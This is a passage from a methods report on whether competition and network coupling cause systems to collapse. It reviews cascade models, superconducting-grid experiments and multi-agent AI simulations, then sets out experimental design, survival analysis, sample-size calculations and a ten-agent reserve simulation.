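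The size of the first shock matters too. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2011) found that dense connections between banks make the system more stable against small shocks but more fragile against large ones. We can see why by comparing ten cafés on one street with two separate streets of five, all with a capacity of 1.3 and q = 1. If two cafés close at once, no others close on the single street. On the separate streets, there is a four in nine chance that both closures are on the same street, which makes the rest of that street close. If three close at once, all ten cafés on the single street close, but only five or six close on the separate streets.

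### When one agent carries much more than the rest

All the cafés so far have had the same load. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) studied networks in which some nodes (points in the network, such as power stations or internet routers) carry far more than others. In the model, traffic between each pair of nodes takes the shortest route, and a node's load is the number of routes that pass through it. Capacity is expensive, so each node can handle only 1 + α times its normal load. The cafés' capacity of 1.3 corresponds to α = 0.3. When a node fails, traffic takes new routes and may overload other nodes.

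Motter and Lai first simulated networks in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. When each node could handle 20 per cent more than its normal load, disabling the most heavily loaded node cut off more than 60 per cent of the network. Even when every node could handle twice its normal load, disabling that node cut off more than 20 per cent. A random failure usually did little damage, because most nodes carried small loads. When all the nodes had three links each, there was no cascade whichever node failed first, even if nodes could handle only 5 per cent more than their normal load.

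Competition could produce an uneven network of this kind if one agent took a large share of the business. Suppose one of the ten cafés grows to a load of 4, leaving the other nine with 0.67 each, and each of the nine cuts its capacity to 1.3 times its new load, or 0.87. If the large café closes and q = 1, the load on each of the others rises to 1.11 and they all close. They would have survived if they had kept their old capacity of 1.3. A system moving towards one winner may therefore be at risk of total collapse from a single closure, even though no single closure could have destroyed it when the cafés were equal.

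### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. When some power stations fail, their computers fail too, which cuts other computers off from the main computer network. Those computers stop working, and then their power stations fail.

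A single random network with an average of four links per node keeps a large connected part until about 75 per cent of its nodes have failed at random. When two such networks depend on each other, both break up after about 39 per cent of the nodes in one of them fail at random. The collapse is abrupt, with about 31 per cent of the nodes still working just before this point and almost none just after it. Having a few highly connected nodes protects a single network against random failures but makes an interdependent pair more vulnerable, because a highly connected node may depend on a poorly connected partner.

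Links between networks can also make large cascades less likely. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, dropped small units of load on random nodes in two connected networks. A node whose load exceeds its capacity passes one unit along each of its links, which may overload its neighbours. As the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.1 to 7.5 per cent, the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network fell by about 70 per cent, because the other network absorbed the excess load. Above 7.5 per cent, the chance rose again.

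An intermediate level of coupling was therefore safest only against one network's largest cascades. Small cascades became more common with every increase in coupling, and the largest cascades across both networks kept growing. Brummitt and colleagues attributed most of that growth to added capacity, since each new link let a node hold more load before passing it on. When they replaced links inside a network with links between networks, without adding any, the largest overall cascades barely grew. An experimenter who tightens coupling by adding links should include a similar comparison, or the effect of the extra load may be mistaken for an effect of coupling.

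### A physical test with superconductors

In *Interdependent superconducting networks* (2023), Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues tested the theory of interdependent networks on a real material. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance when it is cold enough. They stacked two superconducting grids of indium oxide, each 31 lines by 31 lines, with a film of aluminium oxide between them that let heat through but not current. Current therefore linked the segments within each grid, and heat linked each segment to the one facing it in the other grid.

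They varied the temperature and the current, running current first through each grid alone and then through both at once, which coupled them by heat. Alone, each grid lost its superconductivity gradually as it warmed, at every current they tested. When both grids carried 15 microamps or more, they lost it abruptly and at the same temperature. They regained it only at a lower temperature. In simulations at 24 microamps, the grids lost superconductivity at 2.08 degrees above absolute zero and regained it at 1.88.

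Bonamassa and colleagues explain the breakdown as a cascade. A segment that becomes too warm starts to resist the current and gives off heat, which can make the facing segment in the second grid fail too. The current in the second grid then takes other paths and may overload a distant segment, which heats its counterpart in the first grid.

A higher current strengthens this heat coupling, but it also puts more load on each individual grid. Tests on single grids help separate the two effects. When only one grid carried current, raising the current made the loss of superconductivity sharper but never abrupt.

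The material survived, and cooling restored its superconductivity. In this report's terms, the loss of superconductivity was a functional collapse, and it lasted as long as the grids stayed too warm. In the simulations, resistance could stay nearly constant for a long time just above the breakdown temperature while failures continued to spread. During this period, each failed segment caused about one more on average. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin, 2025) describes the same balance at the critical point of interdependent networks. A run that stopped during this period would wrongly count as a survival.

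Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2025), in *The random cascading origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, attribute abrupt breakdown to random cascades driven by dependency between the grids. An earlier version, *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems* (2024), reports that large samples break down abruptly but small ones change smoothly, because small samples give off too little heat to couple the grids strongly. A smaller copy of a system can therefore behave differently because shrinking it also weakens the coupling.

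*From Interdependent Networks to Two-Interactions Physical Systems* (2025) describes the same kind of breakdown in a single grid when heat spreads within it, so two separate grids are not essential. How the grid breaks down also depends on the distance over which heat acts, according to *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (2026). The change is smooth when that distance is short, but at intermediate distances failed patches form and spread, causing an abrupt breakdown.

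### What is missing from the models

The segments of a superconductor do not compete, and neither do the agents in any of the five main cascade models:

| Model | What each agent does | Size of the systems studied |
|---|---|---|
| Watts | Copies its neighbours once enough have switched | Infinite in theory; 1,000 and 10,000 in simulations |
| Motter and Lai | Carries traffic until it has too much | About 5,000 nodes |
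| Buldyrev and colleagues | Works while its partner and its connection do | Infinite in theory |
| Gai and Kapadia | Absorbs losses until its capital runs out | Large random networks |
| Brummitt and colleagues | Passes on load when it has too much | Two networks of 2,000 nodes; two real power grids of 439 and 504 |

These models therefore bear on whether coupling causes collapse, but not on whether competition does, unless someone adds an assumption about how competition changes reserves, loads or links. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that competition could raise reserves, contrary to the café example. They found that a network with more capacity causes larger cascades in a neighbour with less, so self-interested owners might start an arms race to build more. In their model capacity costs nothing, whereas a café with a large reserve has to charge more than its rivals. Competition may therefore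 raise or lower reserves depending on what they cost, so an experimenter could make the cost of reserves one of the treatments.

The agents in these models also cannot cut a link, add capacity or help a neighbour during a cascade. Human participants may do any of these, which could stop a cascade or make it worse if everyone cuts links in a panic.

The sizes in the table matter because several of the predictions are exact only for infinite networks. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that in a finite network the sharp threshold becomes a range of damage within which some networks survive and others break up. The width of this range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes, so it would be about 32 times wider with ten nodes than with 10,000, if the rule holds for systems that small. Even 10,000 nodes can be too few for Watts's theory to be accurate. *A Dynamic Model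 of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports cascades through entire simulated networks of that size under conditions where the theory predicts none.

In a small system, the first shock is also large compared with the whole. Watts's theory is about small shocks, and in his simulations a shock to about one agent in a thousand was small enough. With ten agents, the smallest possible failure removes a tenth of the system. A ten-agent experiment therefore cannot test whether a tiny shock can bring down a huge network, and its predictions should come from calculations or simulations with ten agents.

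## Designing the experiment: treatments, measures and number of runs

An experiment with ten agents can show whether competition, coupling or the two together make that small system collapse, though it cannot imitate a national power grid. The simplest design for this is the two-by-two table from the first section, which has four cells: weak competition with loose coupling (a), strong competition with loose coupling (b), weak competition with tight coupling (c) and strong competition with tight coupling (d). The experimenter assigns each run to a cell at random and mixes the order of the runs. If all the strongly competitive runs came last, the effect of a warm week in the laboratory or an update to an AI model could be mistaken for an effect of competition.

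### Changing competition and coupling separately

Suppose ten cafés serve 100 customers a day. Each café sells ten items and can open only if it has at least nine of them. Under weak competition, each café has ten regulars who never go elsewhere. Under strong competition, all 100 customers compare prices every day. Under loose coupling, each café bakes all ten of its own items, and under tight coupling, each bakes one item for all ten cafés.

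When two ovens fail, two cafés close under loose coupling, but all ten close under tight coupling because each has only eight items. The street loses a fifth of its baking either way, and all four cells have the same numbers of cafés, customers and ovens.

Competition and coupling can be varied separately here because the cafés compete for customers but depend on each other for food. In the earlier café example, coupling was the share of a closed café's customers who went to its neighbours. Customers who switch easily also make cafés compete, so changing that share could change competition as well as coupling.

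Outside shocks should follow the same schedule in every cell, so the same ovens fail on the same days. Computer experiments can do this with a seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices. But if strong competition leads cafés to skip maintenance and more ovens break, the experimenter should leave those extra failures in, because they are an effect of competition.

Other ways to change one treatment at a time include:

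| Treatment | Weaker setting | Stronger setting | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition through pay | A prize split equally | The same prize, mostly for the top performer | Total prize |
| Competition through goals | Maximise the group's total | Maximise your own total | Resources and rules |
| Coupling through observation | Agents see only their own past actions | Agents also see what others did | Payoffs |
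| Coupling through delay | A failure reaches others after five rounds | It reaches them in the same round | Number of links |

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents' goal, using one sentence to tell them to maximise either their own energy or the group's. Its five AI agents spent energy whenever they generated text, earned it by answering questions correctly, and stopped working when they ran out. Agents with the selfish goal never donated energy, while the most generous agent with the group goal spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations. This confirms that the instruction changed behaviour. Without such a check, an experimenter who finds no effect cannot tell whether the treatment made no difference or the agents ignored it. The experiment compares selfish agents with cooperative ones, not with agents that don't interact.

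*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) varied only coupling. Ten AI agents played six games with 0 to 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions. The agents responded to what they saw. More links tended to help the group or make no difference when its members' interests matched the group's, and to harm it when the two conflicted. This resembles an interaction between incentives and coupling, but the games differed in more than their incentives, and the study measured the group's payoff, not its survival.

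One of these games also shows how testing only two levels can mislead. The group earned nothing unless its contributions reached a target. Its average payoff was 3,628 with no links, 3,057 with 40, about 3,570 with 70 and 2,793 with 90. Comparing 0 links with 70 would have shown almost no effect, while comparing 0 with 90 would have shown clear harm. Results varied widely between runs near the middle of this range, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain. A few pilot runs at many levels can show which two to use. The microbial study *Nonlinear Effect of Dispersal Rate on Spatial Synchrony of Predator-Prey Cycles* tested eleven rates of movement between two linked cultures.

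Group size needs to stay fixed too. In experiments that City St George's, a London university, reported in 2026, groups of AI agents could behave in qualitatively different ways as they grew. The experimenter also has to decide whether to replace agents that die, because otherwise a group that starts with ten agents may spend most of a run with four.

Competition may tighten the coupling during a run, so the experimenter should record how tightly coupled the agents become, but still analyse each run in the cell it was randomly assigned to. A second set of runs with fixed reserves and links would show how much of competition's effect depends on changes in coupling.

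### Why scarcity looks like competition

A confounder is something that changes along with a treatment and could explain the result. Scarcity is an easy one to introduce because the simplest way to make agents compete is to give them less to share. But a shortage can destroy a system whether or not its members compete.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used GovSim, a simulation in which AI agents fish a shared lake. Each of five agents needed seven units of fish per round, or 35 in all. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch fell to 28, enough for only four agents. When the agents could not make laws, all five avoided starvation for the full 12 rounds in 52.5 per cent of runs with plentiful fish, 5 per cent with a tight supply and none with the harshest supply. Rehm changed only the lake's capacity, so an experimenter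 who used a smaller lake to represent "strong competition" would have mistaken a large effect of scarcity for an effect of competition.

Scarcity can reverse the effect of another treatment. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), AI agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with limited room. A rule that let them sense and join factions reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six of the 15 agents, but increased them by 8.9 points when there was room for ten.

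The problem also affects experiments with living things. *Limiting opportunities for cheating stabilizes virulence in insect parasitic nematodes* (Shapiro‐Ilan and Raymond, 2016) reports a two-by-two experiment on worms that infect and kill insects. The researchers gave the insects a high or low dose of worms and varied how strongly worms from different insects competed to enter the next round of infection. Each combination of treatments had four independent lines. All eight high-dose lines died out, and none of the low-dose lines did.

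Shapiro‐Ilan and Raymond suspect cheating: the worms and their bacteria release substances that help the whole group exploit an insect, and a worm that contributes less can outcompete its neighbours. A high dose mixes more unrelated worms, giving cheats more opportunities. But it also raised the average number of worms in an insect from about 8 to 100, so each had far less food. A high dose of worms all descended from one parent would help separate the effects of cheating and crowding, because it would keep the crowding but remove most of the conflict between families.

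An experimenter can hold the supply per agent constant or make scarcity a third treatment. Hansen and colleagues varied scarcity by cutting jobs from 12 to 6 per round under both goals. It also helps to calculate whether a planner who controlled every agent could keep the system going, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) does for AI agents sharing an energy supply. If even the planner would fail, a collapse is not evidence that competition caused it.

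A short-sighted harvester in the fishery model could ruin the stock without any rivals, so the experiment also needs a control in which one agent makes every decision. On the café street, one owner would run all ten cafés, with the same ovens, customers and shocks. If that street collapses as often as one with ten rival owners, rivalry is not the cause. All ten cafés must stay open to the owner's control, because reducing the street to one café would change its capacity as well as its management.

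### Defining collapse before the first run

The threshold used to define collapse can reverse the experiment's conclusion. Suppose that 20 strongly competitive runs all settle at 40 per cent of their original output, while 14 of 20 weakly competitive runs stay near 90 per cent and the other six fall to 10 per cent. If collapse means output below half the original level, all the strongly competitive runs collapse, compared with 30 per cent of the weakly competitive runs. If it means output below a quarter, none of the strongly competitive runs collapse, but 30 per cent of the weakly competitive runs still do.

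Competition often leaves a system in a poor but lasting state, so the choice of threshold can easily decide whether a run counts as a collapse. In the fishery model, five harvesters reduced the stock to 0.25, while one left it at 0.55. Every five-harvester run would count as a collapse at a threshold of 0.3, but none would at 0.2.

The best threshold for collapse is a point from which the system cannot recover, if that point is known. Otherwise the experimenter can choose a level with a practical meaning, such as too little food for half the agents, and state how long output must stay below it. Reporting the results for nearby thresholds shows whether the choice matters.

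Studies of the same kind of system already define collapse differently. In the version of GovSim in *Theory of Scene* (2026), a resource collapses when fewer than 5 of its 100 units remain. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) also counts the first starved agent as a collapse. None of Rehm's runs with the harshest supply and no laws avoided starvation, but 20 per cent of them reached the last round with at least one agent still active.

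The choice of measure affects whether competition looks safer in the main experiment by Hansen and colleagues. An average of 2.0 agents per run stopped working at some point under the selfish goal, compared with 2.6 under the group goal, which favors competition. But donations revived some agents under the group goal, and the agents' active rounds added up to about 112 per run, compared with 109 under the selfish goal. Both differences are small, there were only five runs per goal, and neither goal caused a total collapse.

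Some measures change merely because agents die. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) reports that trade between AI agents was highest at a medium cost of living. The two runs at the lowest cost had 11 or 12 trades, compared with 29 at a medium cost and 8 at the highest. But the run at the highest cost ended after 20 turns instead of 60, so it had 0.4 trades per turn, about twice the rate at the lowest cost. The game also stopped once only one agent was left, so we can't tell one winner from total collapse.

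The outcome must be measured in the same way in every combination of treatments. Kuhn, Mamin and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial scales of competition and a growth–motility trade-off*, grew two strains of bacteria in mixed or separate droplets, with or without a network of fibres along which they could spread. Without a network, the researchers counted the bacteria in whole colonies. With one, they removed the colonies and counted only the bacteria that had spread. Their comparisons of mixed with separate droplets are sound, but comparing dishes with and without a network would mix the effect of the network with the change in what they counted.

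### Runs that end before a collapse

The length of a run can also change which systems appear more stable. Suppose 30 per cent of strongly competitive systems collapse within 20 rounds and the rest last indefinitely, while weakly competitive systems have a constant 1 per cent risk of collapse per round. After 20 rounds, 18 per cent of the weakly competitive systems have collapsed, so they appear more stable. After 100 rounds, 63 per cent of them have collapsed, compared with 30 per cent of the strongly competitive systems, so the ranking is reversed.

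Running an experiment for a few more rounds can change its result. In Shapiro‐Ilan and Raymond's experiment with worms, all 16 lines were still alive after six rounds of infection, but the eight high-dose lines died out in the seventh. An experiment that ended after six rounds would have recorded no extinctions, although the high-dose worms were already reproducing less. Warning signs like this, and others such as slower recovery from small disturbances, are worth recording separately from collapse.

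Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, makes better use of data on when runs collapse than a simple count of collapses does. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that some patients have not had the event when a study ends, so their true time to the event is unknown and the observation is called censored. A run that ends without a collapse is also censored, because it shows only that the system lasted at least that long.

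A survival curve plots the estimated share of systems that have not yet collapsed at each time. In the usual Kaplan–Meier method, the curve falls only when a collapse occurs, and the size of each fall depends on how many runs were still under observation. Suppose ten runs start and two collapse in round 20, so the curve falls to 80 per cent. In round 30, four of the remaining eight stop because the money runs out. Two of the four still running collapse in round 50, which halves the curve to 40 per cent. Counting the four unfinished runs as survivors would give 60 per cent, and leaving them out would give 33 per cent.

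A run that stops early can be treated as censored only if the reason it stopped is unrelated to the risk of collapse. The *Survival-Span Method*, a guide for studies of ageing, says that researchers should not censor a subject whose risk of the event has increased. Censoring a run because the computer crashed when agents sent too many messages might break this rule, since a flood of messages could also be a sign that collapse is more likely. The experimenter can compare whole survival curves with a log-rank test, but if the curves cross, as they do in the 20-round and 100-round example, it is better to show the curves and state in advance which time matters.

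### How many runs are enough

Thirty independent runs without a collapse do not rule out a true collapse risk of nearly 10 per cent. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no collapse in 30 runs is (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is 9.5 per cent.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, if none of n patients has an adverse event, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3/n. For 30 runs, that limit is about 10 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more flexible formula for other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit for 30 runs rises to about 14 per cent.

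Comparing two cells takes more runs. Researchers commonly ask for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in either direction. For two risks p₁ and p₂ with an average of m, the number of runs needed in each group is about

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

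The false-alarm rate determines the 1.96, and the power determines the 0.84. With risks of 10 and 30 per cent, the mean risk m is 0.2. The numerator is (1.96 × 0.566 + 0.84 × 0.548)², or about 2.46. Dividing this by the square of the difference between the risks, 0.2², gives 61.5, so the experiment needs 62 runs per group.

Testing whether competition and coupling reinforce each other takes more runs again, because chance affects all four cells. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in cells a, b and c, and 30 per cent in d. The interaction effect, (d − c) − (b − a), is then 20 percentage points. Each cell contributes p(1 − p) to the uncertainty, for a total of 3 × 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.48. The number of runs per cell is

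n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.48 / 0.2² ≈ 94.1

which rounds up to 95, or 380 in all. Smaller effects are much more expensive to detect:

| Risk rises from 10% to | Runs per group to compare two groups | Runs per cell to detect the interaction if only d rises |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 199 | 338 |
| 30% | 62 | 95 |
| 50% | 20 | 26 |

These formulas are approximate, especially when collapses are few, so it is worth simulating the planned analysis before paying for the runs.

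Many studies are far smaller. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) bases its survival rates for groups of AI agents on five runs each. Five runs without a collapse are compatible with a true risk of up to 45 per cent. With five runs in each of two groups, the groups must differ by at least four collapses to reach the usual 5 per cent level in Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small numbers. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) used one run for each combination of settings because runs were expensive and the work was exploratory. Averaging over the combinations can still reveal a large effect of one setting, but a single run cannot show how much the results for a given combination vary by chance.

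Small samples are enough to detect an extreme difference. If the worms' dose had no effect, the chance that all eight extinctions would fall in the high-dose lines was 1 in 12,870. But the experiment could not test whether the effect of dose on extinction depended on how worms from different insects competed, because all the high-dose lines and none of the low-dose lines died out under every form of competition. To test for such an interaction, the experimenter should use pilot runs to find shocks that destroy some systems and spare others.

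The experimenter should test directly whether competition has a larger effect under tight coupling than under loose coupling. Testing the effect separately at each level of coupling often misleads. Suppose each combination of treatments has 50 runs, and competition raises the number of collapses from 5 to 14 under tight coupling and from 5 to 11 under loose coupling. Only the first increase is statistically significant, but the two increases differ by just three collapses, which is well within the range of chance and so is not good evidence of an interaction.

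### Why ten agents in one run are not ten observations

Agents in the same run affect each other, so they do not provide independent evidence. Suppose an experimenter carries out three runs per treatment, with ten agents in each, and all the agents in a run live or die together. Two of the strongly competitive runs collapse, compared with one of the weakly competitive runs. Counting agents gives 20 deaths out of 30 against 10 out of 30, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time if the agents were independent. But each treatment has only three independent runs, and a difference of two collapses to one could easily arise by chance.

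If r is the correlation between the outcomes of agents in the same run, k agents provide about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For ten agents with r = 0.5, this is 1.8. Tight coupling probably increases r, so the error from counting agents as independent is likely to be largest in the tightly coupled treatments, which matter most for testing the claim.

The guide *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest independent entity that can receive its own treatment. When a treatment applies to a whole group of agents, that unit is the run. Counting each agent as a separate unit is a mistake that biologists call pseudoreplication. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) examined studies that treated animals' parents and measured the offspring.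 Only 22 per cent of the studies replicated the right unit, and 46 per cent contained pseudoreplication.

Rounds within a run are not independent, so Johnson's 20 runs of 500 rounds count as 20 observations per setting, not 10,000. The right unit of observation also depends on the question. Rehm's 40 runs per treatment came from eight AI models with five runs each. They provide a fair amount of evidence about those eight models, but for a claim about AI models in general, the sample size is closer to eight.

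### Stating what would refute the claim

A result that is not statistically significant does not refute anything, because the experiment may simply have been too small. To refute a reading of the claim, the results have to rule out any effect large enough to matter. The experimenter decides how large that is before the first run. For an experiment with 95 runs per cell, the list might be:

| Reading | Result that would count against it |
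|---|---|
| Competition raises the risk of collapse | At either level of coupling, the 95% confidence interval for the increase lies wholly below 10 percentage points |
| Tight coupling raises the risk | The same, for the increase due to coupling at either level of competition |
| The two together do more than the sum of their separate effects | The 95% interval for the interaction effect lies wholly below 20 points |
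| Collapse is the usual outcome when both are present | At most 37 of the 95 runs in cell d collapse by the deadline |

The experiment is large enough for these tests if collapses are fairly rare. When the risk is 10 per cent in every cell, the interval for a difference between two cells is the estimate plus or minus about 8.5 percentage points, and the interval for the interaction is plus or minus about 12. An estimate of zero would therefore count against any of the first three readings. For the last reading, 37 collapses in 95 runs would be a rate of 39 per cent, with the upper limit of the interval just below one half.

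If nothing collapses in any cell, the shocks may have been too weak to test the claim. A few extra runs with a shock that should destroy any of the systems would at least confirm that the experiment can detect a collapse. The experimenter should also choose the range of shocks in advance, because the competitive systems will eventually fail if the shocks keep getting stronger.

The experimenter then registers the plan by placing a dated copy where nobody can change it. The plan should include the treatments, the definition of collapse, the length and number of runs, the rule for unfinished runs, the main comparison and the results that would refute each reading. The experimenter must also state in the plan whether the interaction will be measured in percentage points or ratios. The plan can include other people's forecasts.

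Rehm's results show why the plan has to name one main comparison. With plentiful fish, letting agents make laws raised the share of runs without starvation from 52.5 to 75 per cent. Each run with laws was paired with a run without them that used the same model and seed. The outcomes differed in 15 pairs, and in 12 of those the run with laws was the one without starvation. If laws made no difference, a split at least that uneven would have a 3.5 per cent probability. But this was one of six such comparisons, and Rehm's correction for that raised the figure to 21 per cent. The correction would not have been needed if the plan had named this as the only main comparison.

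### A checklist for judging a study

The following questions apply to any study that claims to show competition or tight coupling destroying a system:

1. Did the supply per agent, the number of agents and the outside shocks stay the same when competition changed?
2. Did competition and coupling work through different channels, and did the researchers check that agents responded to each?
3. Could a single agent in charge of everything have kept the system going, and did the researchers try it?
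4. Does "collapse" mean that every agent died, that output fell or that one agent won? Would a slightly different threshold change the conclusion?
5. Did the researchers measure the outcome in the same way in every cell, and does the measure change merely because agents die?
6. How long did the runs last, and what happened to those that stopped early?
7. How many independent runs were there per cell? If none collapsed, what is three divided by that number?
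8. If the study claims that competition and coupling reinforce each other, did it test the interaction itself?
9. How many comparisons did the researchers make, and which one did they name as the main one before they saw the results?
10. What result would have led them to say that the claim was wrong?

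## Running the test as a computer simulation

Simulation is the most practical way to carry out this design because a computer can repeat a whole system thousands of times under identical shocks. But it also makes false conclusions easy to reach, because the programmer writes the rules and a collapse may follow from a rule that has little to do with competition. The simulation below is simple enough to check partly by hand, which helps to expose such rules.

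### The rules in order

Ten agents share a load, like the cafés in the cascade examples. Agent i chooses a reserve rᵢ and can carry a load of up to 1 + rᵢ. All reserves start at 0.5. Each round has these steps:

1. Every agent opens with a load of 1.
2. Each agent fails by itself with probability p.
3. If k of the n agents are closed, a share q of their load moves to the others in equal parts. Each open agent then carries 1 + qk/(n − k).
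4. Every open agent whose load exceeds 1 + rᵢ closes. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no more agents close.
5. If all the agents are closed, the program records a total collapse and ends the run.
6. Each agent earns 1 if it is open and nothing if it is closed. Either way, it pays c for each unit of reserve.
7. After every tenth round, each agent i picks another agent j at random and adopts its reserve with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s(wⱼ − wᵢ))), where w is an agent's average earnings over the last ten rounds. All the agents decide before any of them changes.
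8. Each agent then adds a small random number to its reserve (with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02). A reserve that would fall below 0 becomes 0.

There are only ten places, so one level of reserve can spread only by displacing another. The number s sets the strength of this competition. At s = 0, agents copy each other at random. Suppose c is 0.1 and a rival earns 0.01 more because its reserve is 0.1 smaller. An agent copies that rival with a probability of 52 per cent at s = 10, and almost certainly at s = 1,000. Agents consider copying equally often at every value of s, so s changes only the influence of earnings.

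Coupling is q, as in the cascade examples. Agents earn nothing from the extra load, because otherwise tighter coupling would also reward them for their rivals' failures.

### What to vary and record

| Parameter | Meaning | Values to try |
|---|---|---|
| s | Strength of competition | 0, 10, 100, 1,000 |
| q | Coupling | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
| c | Cost of a unit of reserve per round | 0.02, 0.1, 0.3 |
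| p | Chance that an agent fails by itself | 0.005, 0.02 |
| n | Number of agents | 5, 10, 20 |

These values give 360 combinations. Running each combination 200 times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run, gives 72,000 runs, which an ordinary computer can handle. The main comparison could cross s = 0 and s = 1,000 with q = 0.4 and q = 1, keeping c = 0.1, p = 0.02 and n = 10. Across these four combinations, runs with the same seed should have the same failures in step 2.

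For each run, the program should record the round in which the system collapsed, or that it lasted to the end. It should also record the average reserve over time, the order of closures, and whether each agent failed by itself or through overload. The number of open agents is a better measure of functional collapse than the load they serve. Under loose coupling, most of a closed agent's customers go home, so the load served would fall more than under tight coupling, even with the same number of closures. One agent cannot take over the whole system here, because every agent starts each round with the same load.

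Two results from the cascade examples can reveal programming errors. With copying and random changes turned off, four agents with reserves of 0.3 should collapse in 7.8 per cent of rounds at q = 1 and p = 0.02, and ten agents with the same reserves should collapse in 0.09 per cent. If all ten keep their starting reserve of 0.5, the chance of a collapse within 1,000 rounds is 3 per cent, so a planner could usually keep the system going.

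Step 7 is different in the single-owner control. One owner sets the same reserve for all ten agents, tries a small change to it every ten rounds, and keeps the change if the agents' total earnings rise.

A simulation can be run so many times that even very small differences can be statistically significant, which is rarely a problem in experiments with flasks or human groups. With about 15,000 runs per cell, an increase in the risk of collapse from 10 to 11 per cent would usually be significant. The experimenter still has to decide in advance whether one percentage point matters.

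### A collapse that follows from the rules

We can predict part of what this simulation will do without running it. Suppose q = 1 and all ten agents have reserves of 0.3, so the group survives two closures but not three. One agent then cuts its reserve to 0.12. After one other agent closes, the load on each open agent is 1.11, which the agent with the smaller reserve can still carry. After two others close, the load rises to 1.25 and that agent closes too. This third closure raises the load on the remaining agents to 1.43, so they all close.

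The cut does harm only in rounds that nobody survives, so it never leaves the agent poorer than its rivals. It saves 0.018 per round, so copying tends to spread it whenever s is above 0. But this one cut raises the chance of total collapse from 0.09 to 1.3 per cent per round. The same argument applies to the next cut, and at any coupling above zero.

The agents cut their reserves because they copy whoever has recently earned more and never consider the risk of losing everything. Self-interest alone would not lead them to do this. An agent that expected to earn about 1 in each of the next 100 rounds would lose about 1.2 on average by accepting the extra risk for a single round, far more than it would save. The result therefore matches the route through selection that AI Impacts described, rather than the one through deliberate choice.

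Competition might destroy the system without producing the interaction effect. If all the reserves fell to zero, one closure would raise the load to 1.04 at q = 0.4 and bring down all ten agents, just as it would at q = 1. Strong competition could therefore cause collapse at both levels of coupling if the simulation ran long enough. A programmer who reported only that the competitive systems collapsed would mostly be describing the consequences of steps 4, 5 and 7.

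### When selection drives a population extinct

Biologists have studied a similar process, called evolutionary suicide, in which natural selection changes a viable population until it can no longer survive. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give an example with consumers that harvest a living resource. Without harvesting, the resource settles at a density of 1, but it dies out if it falls below 0.125. Consumers that harvest more intensively have more offspring and suffer no direct disadvantage. Selection therefore makes harvesting more intensive until the resource collapses and the consumers die out.

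The collapse is sudden. In one version, the consumers also compete directly, so crowding raises their death rate. At a harvesting intensity of 3, the resource and consumers can coexist at a stable level. At about 4.28 that level disappears, and at higher intensities every starting point leads to extinction. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite a proof that selection can drive a population extinct only through such a jump, not if the population shrinks smoothly to zero as the trait changes.

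Competition has two opposite effects in this model. Selection for greedier consumers destroys the resource, but direct competition protects it for a while by limiting the number of consumers. When Parvinen and Dieckmann removed the deaths from crowding and changed nothing else, extinction came at an intensity of about 0.224, roughly a nineteenth of the level with those deaths included. The warning sign also changed, from a steady decline in both populations to growing booms and busts.

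Evolutionary suicide can happen without a conflict between individual and group. In another of their models, a population of size x has sx²e⁻ˣ members in the next generation, where s is now a growth rate that selection always increases. The x² represents the difficulty of finding a mate when there are few others. When s reaches about 19.63, the population can grow to 10.6 and then fall to 0.054 in the next generation. Below that size it cannot recover. One type's advantage over another does not depend on what the rest of the population does, so the population collapses because it overshoots, not because its members race to exploit a shared resource.

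Both models depend on a point of no recovery, as the fishery did. They also leave out any disadvantage that would stop the trait from increasing. Kokko and Brooks (2003), in *Sexy to die for?*, argue that evolutionary suicide is unlikely in a predictable environment unless the harm from a trait falls on individuals other than its bearer. The ten-agent simulation is similar because an agent that cuts its reserve keeps the savings while all ten bear the risk.

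Sometimes the term that causes the collapse is easy to find in the equations. The cells in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* compete for nutrients, and some use an inefficient process that produces lactic acid. In a version with an extra death term for the acid's toxicity, the population dies out once about 10 per cent of the cells use that process. The extra term may be realistic, but the result applies to toxic competitors rather than to competitors in general.

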